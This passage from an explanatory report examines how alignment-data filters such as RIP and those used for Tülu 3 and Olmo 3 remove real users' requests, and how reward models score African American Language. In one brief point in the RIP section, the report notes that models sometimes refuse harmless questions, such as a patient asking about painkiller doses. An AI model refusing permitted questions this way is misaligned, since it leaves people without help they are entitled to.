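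WildChat made up 11% of the supervised data, and requests written by GPT-4o made up 30%. For each one GPT-4o wrote, the team gave it one of about 250,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked for a math problem, a coding problem or an instruction that such a person might write. The total share of model-written requests is higher, because several of the other datasets also contain them.

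Lambert and colleagues then tested what each source contributed by leaving it out and retraining their 8-billion-parameter model.

| Supervised data | Average over 12 tests | Open-ended chat | Following exact instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 95.2 |
| Without the invented-persona requests | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 93.9 |

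Removing real users' requests cut the score for open-ended chat by two-fifths but made little difference to the average. A developer who looked only at the average would value the two sources about equally, and could produce more of the synthetic one at will. The comparison is slightly unfair to WildChat, since it removes 100,000 real requests in one case and about 285,000 synthetic ones in the other. It also can't show how either source affects results for people who write like the tenant, because the team did not break down the scores by the kind of English in the question.

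### Olmo 3 and the limits on WildChat

Olmo 3 comes in a version that reasons at length before answering and a quicker version for everyday chat. The share of WildChat requests varies widely between them and between training stages. These shares follow from the counts in *Olmo 3*:

| Training stage | WildChat requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (32B), supervised | 76,209 | 3.4% |
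| Reasoning model, preference tuning | 40,701 | 20.4% |
| Reasoning model, reinforcement learning | 7,129 | 6.8% |
| Chat model, supervised | 302,406 | 14.1% |
| Chat model, preference tuning | 30,248 | 11.6% |
| Chat model, reinforcement learning | 18,761 | 10.9% |

At least a fifth of the requests in the chat model's supervised data are synthetic. About 255,000 came from Tülu 3's invented personas, and roughly 200,000 more from simulated conversations in which a model plays both a user and an assistant with software tools.

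Early on, the team decided that WildChat should never exceed 35% of the requests for the chat model's preference tuning. A footnote gives the reason: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." This is a joke, but it is also a judgment about the quality of real users' requests as a group, and it gives no criterion that an outsider could check. The limit probably had little effect, since WildChat's final share was only a third of it.

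Another part of the Olmo 3 report shows how a small overall loss can hide a large one. Each phase of filtering, according to the team, removed between 0% and 1% of most of its data. Before training the larger reasoning model, the team filtered the smaller model's supervised data again. It took out irrelevant requests, such as those for a photo, and answers in which the model identified itself as some other company's product. Comparing the counts for the two models gives the loss from each source:

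| Source of the requests | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 83,054 | 76,209 | 8.2% |
| OpenAssistant (written by volunteers) | 6,800 | 6,647 | 2.3% |
| Aya (many languages) | 98,597 | 97,156 | 1.5% |
| Invented personas | 223,123 | 220,530 | 1.2% |
| All sources | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 0.6% |

WildChat made up under 4% of the data but nearly half of what was removed. Much of this is expected, because real people ask text-only models for pictures and models playing personas mostly don't. The three sets of safety requests also lost between 3% and 7% of their requests. The figures therefore don't show a bias against any group of writers, but they show that overall retention can be above 99% while retention for one source is much lower, and the same could be true for one group of users.

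The Olmo 3 team's topic filter reduced the number of greetings, which might affect learners in particular, since a person practicing English conversation might well type them. The team sorted requests into categories that OpenAI had developed for studying ChatGPT use, and reports that the filter improved the model's behavior on a small set of questions the team had written for informal testing. Classifiers of this sort can also label a message "unclear" when it is hard to tell what the user wants, as the one in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) does. The Olmo 3 team's examples of irrelevant topics don't include unclear messages, so there is no evidence that it removed them.

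A further filter discarded any answer in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, to keep the reasoning model from switching out of English. Discarding an answer also removes the request that prompted it. The filter would therefore remove a Chinese speaker's request to have an English sentence explained in Chinese, however clearly it was written.

### Requests that stay in the data but lose their wording

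For reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team used two sets of general requests, one from users and one from the Tülu 3 data. The user requests came from WildChat-4.8M, a larger release of the WildChat log, and the team took only those that were in English and needed no math or code. It had GPT-4.1 rewrite the Tülu 3 requests "for better clarity". To remove noisy or overly difficult requests, it then had another model answer each rewritten request eight times, and dropped those whose answers shared, on average, too few or too many words with a reference answer.

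A retention rate would count a rewritten request as kept, even if the rewrite changed its wording or meaning. GPT-4.1 might turn the tenant's message into "How do I write a letter asking my landlord to return my deposit?" The model trained on that version would still learn to help with deposits, but it would get no practice in reading the tenant's own wording. If GPT-4.1 misread "for him", the model would learn to answer a question that nobody had asked. An audit of alignment data therefore needs to check whether the original wording survived as well as whether the request did. In this pipeline, the issue affects 7,129 requests for the reasoning model and 18,955 for the chat model, though some of those were synthetic to begin with.

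### How one team's choices spread

Other researchers reuse these datasets and inherit the original developers' choices. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects models' behavior, used Olmo 3's supervised and preference data unchanged, so the training data for its models also lacks whatever the topic filter removed for Olmo 3.

Teams that go back to WildChat itself add their own filters, including the one that kept 4,538 of 20,000 requests. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes dropping every conversation with only one user message, because the goal was to model longer exchanges. About 59% of conversations in the original WildChat are that short. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to the answers they got, so they also needed users who wrote back. In their sample of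 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team recovered some of the neutral messages and discarded the other neutral ones. Neither project learns from a tenant who takes the first draft of a letter and leaves, whether the draft was excellent or useless.

Peng and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the number of people in the data matters. They built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on data from more users did better at each size they tried. A developer who can use only a fixed number of examples would therefore do well to collect them from more people. However, the experiment varied the number of users and not their dialect or fluency, so by its measure ten thousand programmers would be more diverse than one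 thousand people from all walks of life.

### What outsiders can and can't check

The tables of requests in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 count requests by source dataset and don't give retention rates by dialect, fluency or country. Some of these rates could be calculated from the released data. WildChat labels each conversation with a country and each turn with a language, so an auditor could match the 100,000 WildChat requests in Tülu 3's public data to the original log and calculate how many from Russia, Canada or Japan were kept. Matching would be harder for requests that a model had rewritten.

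Commercial developers disclose some information about the requests they train on, but not enough to show whose are filtered out. The InstructGPT paper gives the number of requests at each stage and some of the rules for removing them. Privacy policies like those that King and colleagues read determine whose chats can be considered for training, but don't reveal whose remain after filtering. A company's failure to disclose this is not evidence that its filters are harsh or that they are fair.

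Even if developers disclosed everything, an auditor would have to infer users' dialect and fluency from the requests themselves, because WildChat has no self-reported data on either. Those inferences could be wrong, as the tweet-based dialect model's were on web pages. The auditor could instead run the filter on text whose writers are already known, or on the same request written in two kinds of English.

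## A filter that kept 4,538 of 20,000 real requests

Researchers at Meta have published enough about one quality filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), for outsiders to estimate what it removed. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the filter on 20,000 WildChat requests and kept 4,538, or 22.7%. A model trained on those 4,538 requests scored higher than one trained on all 20,000.

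RIP filters requests by the answers a model gives to them, not by their wording. The team reasoned that an unclear request will sometimes produce a bad answer, and that its answers will vary more because the model has to guess what the user wants. If this works as intended, a learner's errors shouldn't matter as long as the model understands the request.

### From 64 answers to one decision

The team started with more than 250,000 WildChat requests. It removed requests WildChat labels as non-English and about 70,000 copies of a template for the image generator Midjourney. It then took 20,000 of the 190,000 distinct opening messages that remained. The 22.7% retention rate therefore excludes people who wrote in other languages, because the team removed their requests before applying RIP.

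Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the team wanted to improve, then answered each request 64 times. A reward model called ArmoRM scored every answer. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one in a DPO training pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

If x is the request and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, RIP calculates three numbers:

- **Score of the worst answer:** m₁ = r(x, y_worst)
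- **Length of the worst answer:** m₂ = length(y_worst)
- **Gap between best and worst:** m₃ = r(x, y_best) − r(x, y_worst)

A request stays if m₁ and m₂ are high enough and m₃ is low enough. The team tried several cutoffs and got its best model by setting all three at the median. At that setting, the worst answer had to score at least 0.126 and be at least 1,878 characters long (about 300 words), and the gap could be no more than 0.042. The paper gives no unit for length, but characters fit its other figures.

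Each test alone would remove half of the requests. If the tests were unrelated, only an eighth, or 2,500, would pass all three. More passed because the tests tend to reject the same requests. A very short answer, for example, often scores badly too. The first two tests left 6,762 requests, and the gap test removed another 2,224.

Because the filter depends on the worst of 64 answers, a rare misreading can decide whether a request is kept. If Llama misreads a request one time in twenty, the chance that at least one of the 64 answers contains the misreading is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, compared with 34% for eight answers. The team found that filtering helped more with 64 answers than with eight, so developers have a reason to sample many.

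### How much the filter helped

The team tested its models on three sets of requests and used other language models to grade the answers. AlpacaEval2 has 805 requests and corrects scores for answer length, Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, and WildBench has 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat.

| Filter | Requests kept | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
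| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| LLM judge: is the request useful or not? | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| LLM judge: score from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| More complex requests | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| More varied requests | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Best and worst answers share more words | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP had the highest score on every test, but its clear lead was on AlpacaEval2. On Arena-Hard, the useful-or-not judge and the word-overlap filter scored within about a point of RIP, which is inside the margin of error. RIP also improved a larger model, Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, raising its AlpacaEval2 score from 54.3 to 67.7 and its Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9.

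The size of the gain depends on which model grades the answers. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, repeated the comparison of filtered and unfiltered WildChat requests with a different reward model and two judges. When GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, filtering raised AlpacaEval2 from 49.1 to 57.6 and Arena-Hard from 52.7 to 59.1. When GPT-4o graded them, AlpacaEval2 rose only from 43.0 to 44.5, and Arena-Hard fell from 42.6 to 41.7. Some of the apparent improvement may come from how GPT-4 Turbo grades rather than from a better model.

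Yu and colleagues also tried keeping every request and pairing the best answer with one at the 25th percentile instead of the worst. This did not improve the AlpacaEval2 score, but it raised Arena-Hard from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5. Those increases are about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and almost three-quarters of its gain on WildBench. Yu and colleagues concluded from the remaining difference that the problem lies in the requests and not in the pairing. A developer who cared about whose requests stay in the data could reasonably conclude instead that much of the benefit is available without removing any.

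### What the filter removed

To see what RIP had removed, the team asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B to rate requests by their usefulness for training, from 1 (useful) to 5 (harmful). It counted a request as low quality if both models gave it a 4 or a 5. By this measure, 22.9% of requests were low quality before filtering and 8.9% afterward. Applying these percentages to the numbers of requests gives the following counts, which are derived and do not appear in the paper:

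| | Before | Kept | Removed | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low quality | 4,580 | 404 | 4,176 | 9% |
| Not rated low quality | 15,420 | 4,134 | 11,286 | 27% |
| All | 20,000 | 4,538 | 15,462 | 23% |

About 73% of the removed requests had not been rated low quality. The filter favored better-rated requests by about three to one, but it was so strict that it still removed nearly three-quarters of them.

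A developer might want to remove some of the seven in ten for safety. The team had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B answer each request three times, and counted a request as unsafe if any answer was a refusal on safety grounds. This covered 12.27% of requests, or about 2,450, and RIP removed all of them. The share of removed requests that were neither low quality nor unsafe is between 57%, if none of the unsafe requests were also rated low quality, and 73%, if all of them were.

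The paper is also inconsistent about how many requests the models rated, giving the first 10,000 from WildChat in the text but 20,000 in the caption of the results table. If 10,000 is right, the percentages still apply as long as those requests resemble the rest. When the team read through the ratings, it found that the models had sometimes given a poor request a 2 or a 3 instead of a low rating.

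Many of the removed requests had little value. The team looked at four clusters, totaling about 2,200 requests, that the first two tests had mostly removed. The largest held 804 movie scripts with no instruction attached. The example script features Monika and Natsuki, two of the *Doki Doki Literature Club* characters that appeared often in Olmo 3's data. Another cluster held 279 story excerpts, also without instructions, so nobody can tell whether the writer wanted a summary, a sequel or a spelling check.

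### A vague but sincere request

The requests that failed only the gap test are harder to dismiss. One reads "write script for delegating fb group". It leaves out the articles and abbreviates "Facebook", so the writer could be learning English or just in a hurry. Either way, they probably run a Facebook group and want help sharing the work.

The paper groups this request with those that passed the first two tests, and its general account suggests how each test went:

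1. **Score:** Running a Facebook group is a familiar subject, so even the worst of Llama's 64 answers was probably sensible. It scored above the median for worst answers.
2. **Length:** A script usually comes with an explanation of how to use it, so the worst answer was long enough.
3. **Gap:** "Script" could mean a computer program that assigns tasks or a message telling members who will do what. The request doesn't say which, so the answers probably differed. The gap between the best and the worst was too large, and the filter removed the request.

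The request belongs to a cluster of 237, mostly about software. The team noticed that the worst answers in this cluster were much longer and more complicated than the best ones, although both scored well. Many users would probably have been satisfied with either, but the gap test still counts the difference as a fault in the request.

RIP kept another request from the same cluster, which begins "i am getting access denined when i try to put local files" and asks how to fix a failed upload to a remote server. The request has a spelling mistake and no punctuation, but it explains what the user was doing and what went wrong. Two examples are weak evidence, but they fit the team's reasoning that the filter responds to vagueness rather than writing errors.

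Yu and colleagues acknowledge that requests with larger gaps "are not necessarily low-quality", and that technical questions often need precise details to get a consistent answer. They hypothesize that vague requests with widely varying answers help less in preference tuning. That hypothesis is about what improves the model's scores, not whether the user's need was genuine or the request made sense.

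The gap test also added little after the first two tests. With only those two, the model scored 57.1 on AlpacaEval2, 42.3 on Arena-Hard and 45.5 on WildBench. The gap test removed another 2,224 requests and raised these scores by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. Only AlpacaEval2's raw win rate, which doesn't correct for length, rose more, from 52.9 to 57.2. The team did have reason to distrust large gaps, because in separate tests on a validation set, training on the half of the requests with the largest gaps gave worse results than training on all of them.

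### Niche needs, short answers and refusals

The person with the Facebook group might have avoided the problem by giving more detail. RIP also kept a niche request about machine code from an old MS-DOS game. The user had explained where the code came from, which parts were already identified, and exactly what the answer should contain. An unusual request can therefore pass the filter if the user specifies it thoroughly. This favors people who write easily and know the technical terms.

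Even a clear request can fail the filter if the model knows little about the subject. If a patient asks in perfect English about a rare bowel disease, an 8-billion-parameter model has probably seen much less about that disease than about flu, so its worst answer is likely to be worse and its answers less consistent. RIP would then treat the request as low quality because of the model's ignorance. Which requests RIP keeps does depend partly on which model answers them. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 82.9 on Arena-Hard when the team selected requests using that model's own answers, but 76.7 when it used the smaller model's. Removing such requests may still make sense, since a model learns little from a pair of bad answers. But a developer who removes them should get better answers from another source, or the model will stay weak on the same subjects.

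The length test may affect people with ordinary needs even more. The Manchester tenant needs a letter to a landlord, and a good one might be 150 words long. The worst of the 64 answers would have to be about 300 words long for the request to stay. The filter would remove the request even if all 64 letters were excellent, because a good letter here is short.

Something similar happened to 646 requests in the team's sample that share a template asking for a very short, concise and clear reply to a chat message. For about 90% of them, the worst answer was in the bottom quarter for both length and score. The template probably came from a program or one persistent user, but the same rule would affect someone with limited English who asks for a short answer in simple words. On HelpSteer2, a collection of about 10,000 requests with answers rated by people, the best version of RIP used only the length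 test.

Refusals are usually short and score badly, so a single refusal among 64 answers can be enough to remove a request. This helps explain why RIP removed every request that the team had counted as unsafe. Many of those probably should have been removed. But models also sometimes refuse harmless questions, such as when a patient asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. If the filter removes those too, preference tuning doesn't train the model to tell harmless requests from unsafe ones.

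Yu and colleagues did not measure who wrote the requests that RIP removed, so its effect on learners, dialect speakers or people with low literacy is a prediction. It could be wrong, because fluent programmers send vague requests too, and much of what the filter removed came from people writing fan fiction. The reward model's input also includes the request as well as the answer. If it scores answers to requests in one dialect lower, speakers of that dialect will lose more requests even when Llama interprets them correctly.

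The team released the filtered requests, so an auditor could at least compare users' countries before and after filtering, as with Tülu 3. No published study appears to have done so.

### Who used the filter next

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, the Meta paper whose recipe for spotting unclear requests appeared earlier, took its filtering method from RIP. The team trained a model on WildChat users' reactions to the answers they received. They kept RIP's length cutoff of 1,878 but used a different reward model and had to choose new score cutoffs. The paper also estimated from a sample of 5,000 WildChat users that 36% prefer concise answers and 24% prefer answers that beginners can easily understand. Requiring a minimum length for the worst answer fits poorly with both preferences.

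In that project, training without filtering raised scores by 2.5 points on a test based on individual users and by 3.3 on standard tests. With filtering, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7. The difference can't all be attributed to RIP, because the filtering also discarded rewritten answers that scored lower than the originals.

The team removed users with fewer than three conversations. It also removed those with more than 100, reasoning that such accounts often belong to programs sending automatic requests. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also exclude a learner who has a chatbot check every email. The team also dropped conversations of more than ten turns. It found that 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn were further attempts at the same task with some feedback for the model. The limit therefore removes conversations in which people had to keep trying, and these people may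 include those whom models misunderstand most often.

These cuts conflict with another of the paper's findings. A model trained on conversations from 1,268 users did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from ten users, which agrees with what Peng and colleagues found for reward models. If variety among users helps, excluding whole kinds of users loses some of that benefit, even if each exclusion looks reasonable.

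### One cutoff for every topic

*CoT-Self-Instruct* reports a side effect of RIP that the original paper did not mention. When the team used RIP to choose among model-written requests, a single cutoff changed the mix of topics. Scores differ by topic, so a cutoff that removes a few requests about one subject may remove most of those about another. To avoid comparing scores across topics, the team generated 32 requests from each small set of examples and kept the one with the highest score.

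A single cutoff could shrink learners' share of the data in the same way, if answers to their requests score slightly lower on average. Selecting the best requests within each group would prevent this, but developers usually don't know whether a writer is a learner, whereas software can label a request's topic fairly easily. The team also took its examples from the WildChat requests that RIP had already filtered, so the new requests resemble the ones it kept.

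A data recipe from outside Meta had a similar side effect. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined five public sets of preference data. They kept only examples in which a judge model rated the request good or excellent and a reward model agreed with the choice of answer, then removed those whose preferred answers scored lowest. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the remaining data, down from 48.6% or 38% in Tülu 3's preference data, the largest of the five sets. The paper gives both earlier figures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Models trained on the filtered data were slightly worse at following exact instructions than models trained on the Tülu 3 data alone.

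The team fixed this partly by relaxing its standards. After adding more math and code, it brought in 3,000 requests for information or reasoning that the judge had rated average but whose answers scored well. The average score over 14 tests rose from 55.4 to 56.0 for one model and from 61.6 to 62.1 for another. The improvement is small and might come from having more data, but it suggests that an average request with a good answer can be worth keeping. The team also found programming requests rated "very poor", with missing or contradictory details, whose answers contained working code. The models had filled the gaps with reasonable assumptions.

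### When a large gap is a reason to keep a request

Some other developers use nearly the opposite of RIP's gap test in reinforcement learning. They score several answers to each request and discard the request if the best answer barely beats the average. They regard a small spread as a sign that the reward model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, so the model being trained has nothing to learn. For a similar reason, the Olmo 3 team removed requests whose answers all earned the same reward. *ReNCE* (2026) goes further and trains only on requests that the model gets wrong at least half the time, but not every time.

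The disagreement extends to preference tuning. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes discarding the pairs of answers that differ least, whereas RIP discards those that differ most. When the team discarded 90% of the pairs this way, scores fell sharply, which suggests some of the pairs with similar answers were useful too.

These rules don't strictly contradict each other, because they suit different training methods and different ways of scoring answers. But they show that whether a request counts as "low quality" depends on the rule as well as on what somebody typed. The request about the Facebook group failed RIP because the scores of its answers varied too much, and another developer could have kept it because of that same variation.

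## Reward models tested on African American Language

Filters like RIP rely on reward models, which may score an answer lower when the request is in a dialect. The closest tests of this involve African American Language (AAL).

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models score texts in AAL and in mainstream American English, the variety that American schools and newspapers treat as standard. The models had roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. Some were chat models trained with DPO, for which the team calculated a score from how much more probable the training had made each answer.

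### Translating a benchmark by rule

The team started from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Each item has a request and two answers, and the reward model should give the better answer the higher score. The team used GPT-4o to remove items containing code, because translation would have broken it, leaving 1,843 of 2,985 items.

Two programs then translated each request and both of its answers into AAL. The first applies ten grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is". In an earlier project, three AAL speakers had checked these rules and accepted the results at least 91.4% of the time. The second changes spelling to suggest pronunciation, as in "deh" for "the". AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

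The team also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Most pairs were a tweet in AAL and a rewrite of it in mainstream English. The team matched each text with an empty request because the texts weren't written as answers.

### What the reward models scored higher

All 17 models chose the better answer less often in AAL. Average accuracy fell by 4 points, from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost about a seventh of their advantage over guessing. Individual drops ranged from 1 to 7 points. The most accurate model, at 89%, dropped 4 points.

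One item is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" For this wording, a reward model called Matter correctly scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234", but it scored "1234" higher when the item became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another item is "What is identity theft?" After translation to "What identity theft?", a different model scored a refusal to help above a good explanation.

The dialect of the request cannot explain every flipped choice, because in four of the eight flipped items that Mire and colleagues print, the request is identical in both versions and only the answers differ. For the request "Divide 45 by 9", for example, the correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and the reward model scored the wrong answer, 22.5, above it.

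The team's other two results compare scores directly. Reward models use different scales, so the team reported Cohen's d, which is the average difference between two sets of scores divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In this table, a positive number means mainstream English scored higher.

| Texts compared | Models that scored mainstream English significantly higher | Range of Cohen's d |
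|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answers, original and translated | 17 of 17 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Texts written by people, with no request | 6 of 17 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Two versions of an answer to a mainstream request | 17 of 17 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Two versions of an answer to an AAL request | 17 of 17 | 0.34 to 0.85 |

On the texts written by people, nine models scored AAL significantly higher and two showed no significant difference.

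The third result, in the last two rows, is that the dialect of the request made little difference. The average preference for the mainstream answer was 0.62 after a mainstream request and 0.57 after an AAL request. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL in mainstream English, which may be what AAL speakers want.

This preference may come partly from the language models that developers turn into reward models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models and found that all of them gave mainstream continuations a higher probability than AAL ones, even after a passage in AAL. Results varied more when the models had to pick one of two continuations. After AAL passages, Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the mainstream one 59.9% of the time, while Google's Gemma 3 picked the AAL one 63.4% of the time.

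### How rare AAL is in the training data

Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models handle AAL worse partly because their training data contain so little of it. They scored public training data for 13 of the reward models using Blodgett's dialect model, which was developed for tweets and is based on vocabulary. The data averaged AAL scores between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAL texts. The untranslated RewardBench answers scored 0.06, so the training data look about as little like AAL as ordinary chatbot answers do.

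That dialect model is unreliable outside tweets, but a newer count based on grammar gives a similar result. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) searched the requests in several public preference datasets for grammatical features of AAL or Singaporean English. The search flagged 0.81% of requests in the data for one version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. That figure is too high because many matches were story templates, code or names. For WildChat, the study estimates that about 0.12% of requests contain AAL, with a plausible range of 0.04% to 0.25%.

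Both counts miss AAL speakers who switch to mainstream English when using a chatbot, which some do to get better answers. The scarcity of AAL may explain the lower accuracy, but Mire and colleagues did not test this by training a reward model on more AAL.

### How far the results survive the translation

The translated benchmark may test how reward models handle odd spelling as much as how they handle AAL. Hardly anyone, in any dialect, writes long safety warnings in phonetic spelling. The tweet-based dialect model gave the translated answers an AAL score of 0.10, lower than the 0.19 it gave the mainstream rewrites of the tweets.

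Reward models handle other small changes badly too. *reWordBench* (2025), a study from Meta, altered the texts that reward models score in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, and accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Some of the 4-point drop could therefore come from unfamiliar wording in general, rather than from African American Language specifically. Testing this would require a version of the benchmark with random misspellings, which Mire and colleagues did not include.

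In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested chat models on altered reasoning problems. Rewriting the problems in African American Language (AAL) lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. AAL therefore seems to reduce chat models' accuracy more than noise does, but the study did not repeat this comparison with reward models.

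The accuracy result is the best supported. Twelve models did significantly worse on text with AAL features, and AAL speakers checked the rules for those features. The size of the drop for natural AAL is unknown. The result also depends on the assumption that the better answer stays better after translation, which is doubtful when the translated answer ends in "9 5".

The second result is much weaker. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher when a program had produced the AAL version, but only six did when people had written both. One possible reason is that reward models score original text higher than altered text, since the original is the mainstream version in the benchmark but the AAL version in the tweets. The empty request may also have contributed, because reward models normally score responses to a request. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that reward models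 penalize AAL.

The third result uses the same translated answers, so the reward models may have scored them lower only because of the strange spelling. Even so, an AAL request did little to raise the score of an AAL answer.

### Tests on newer reward models

Elle also ran the study closest to a replication on newer reward models. It used 1,200 problems in programming, math, logic and planning, each written in both AAL and mainstream English, with the same correct answer attached to both versions. Ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters scored both versions with that answer. Any difference in score had to come from the request, so this test is more relevant to filtering than the original.

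Five models gave significantly higher scores after the mainstream request, three gave higher scores after the AAL request, and two showed no significant difference. Averaged across models, programming problems scored higher in mainstream English, logic and planning problems scored higher in AAL, and math showed no significant difference. The Allen Institute for AI built two of the reward models from the same Llama model, one from the version before chat training and one from the version after it, and the two differed in which dialect scored higher.

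The average effects by topic were small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25. Some individual models preferred mainstream requests more strongly, up to a d of about 0.4 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (calculated from the paper's test statistics). The study scored only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the newer models are also worse at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL.

Elle then had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Items found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than items found only in the mainstream texts, such as "regardless". This suggests that reward models don't simply penalize dialect words, but it isn't strong evidence that they prefer dialect, because "regardless" is a poor answer to that question in any variety of English.

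Choosing a more accurate reward model may not solve the problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a model's rank on a standard benchmark did not predict how strongly it favored gender and occupational stereotypes. That study did not test dialect, but the Skywork model with the strongest preference for mainstream requests was also the most accurate of the 24 models that another study, *RMGAP*, tested on comparing pairs of answers.

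### Style, wording and opinions

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organization. They also wrote a request to suit each answer. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

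The Skywork model chose the more suitable of two answers 70% of the time. No model picked the best of all four answers more than 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team also reworded each request twice without changing its meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time.

Such instability could affect anyone whose request is near a filter's cutoff, whatever their dialect. But Zhou and Li used only model-written text and did not test dialect or users' backgrounds. Real requests from people with limited English could produce larger or smaller shifts.

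*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges and found that they preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. They also overvalued vague answers and jargon, and the study traced biases like these to the training data. A short answer in everyday words would tend to score badly, which could work against people who need plain answers, such as some learners.

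Reward models show a different pattern for opinions than for dialect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared how seven older reward models scored survey answers with how 60 groups of Americans answered. The models consistently matched some groups better than others, and the best matches were people from the American South with less formal education. A reward model could therefore match a group's opinions but handle its dialect badly, so testing for one can't replace testing for the other.

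### From biased scores to dropped requests

Mire and colleagues did not test a filter, so any conclusion about filtering is an inference. If a reward model scores answers to AAL requests less reliably, its scores may vary more widely. The lowest of 64 scores would then be lower, and the gap between highest and lowest would be larger. RIP drops requests for either reason, so it would drop more AAL requests.

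The effect could be considerable because RIP uses the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If 64 scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 4.7 standard deviations. Scores that vary 10% more would widen that gap by 10%, enough to push some requests past the cutoff.

The 4-point drop in accuracy could come from scores that vary more, or from the reward model giving good and bad answers nearly the same score. In the second case, the gap would shrink and RIP's gap test would keep more AAL requests.

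A second difficulty is that the accuracy test put the answers into AAL as well, whereas a chat model will usually answer an AAL request in mainstream English. A test of a filter should compare the scores that the same mainstream answer gets after an AAL request and after a mainstream request. Mire and colleagues collected both sets of scores when testing their third result, but their paper doesn't report this comparison. Elle made the comparison and found mostly small differences, in both directions. Even a small difference can matter when the cutoff is strict, but a filter built on some of these models would favor AAL requests.

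AAL requests could also be dropped because the chat model answers them worse. All eight chat models that Elle tested solved fewer problems when they were written in AAL. The largest drop, from 55.9% to 50.2%, was for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the 64 answers for RIP. More wrong answers would lower the worst score even if the reward model treated both dialects equally.

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, offer a possible mechanism. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect whether a request resembled the writing of a competent or friendly person. AAL texts scored lower than mainstream ones on both, especially competence. In a separate sample of 2,000 real requests, lower scores on either measure predicted answers that another model rated worse. This is a correlation, and requests that read as careless or hostile may also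 be harder to answer well.

The simplest audit would look for AAL requests among the 20,000 that RIP was applied to. At the estimated rate of 0.12%, there would be only about 24, and RIP would keep five or six of them if it treated them like other requests. That sample is too small to calculate a reliable retention rate.

In a better test, AAL speakers would write everyday requests, each in both AAL and mainstream English. With 1,000 pairs, Llama would have to write 128,000 answers, a tenth of the number in the original RIP experiment. The researchers would apply the same reward model and cutoffs to both versions and compare retention rates.

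If RIP kept fewer of the AAL requests, researchers could have the reward model score the same answers again, paired with the mainstream wording of the requests. If the retention rate then rose to the mainstream level, the reward model caused the loss, and if it stayed low, the problem was in the answers themselves. A third version of each request, with random misspellings, would show whether the filter responds to AAL in particular or to any unusual text. No published study appears to have run this test on RIP or any other filter based on reward scores.

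## LLM judges that grade requests and answers

Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge follows written grading instructions, so a developer can use it to grade anything, including unanswered requests. Some developers already choose training data this way. The recipe by Djuhera and colleagues, for example, kept mainly requests that a judge had rated good or excellent.

The best-documented case is Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult requests that Meta used to test RIP. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain how they used a model to pick the requests from 200,000. They were building a test, but a developer could use the same method to select training data.

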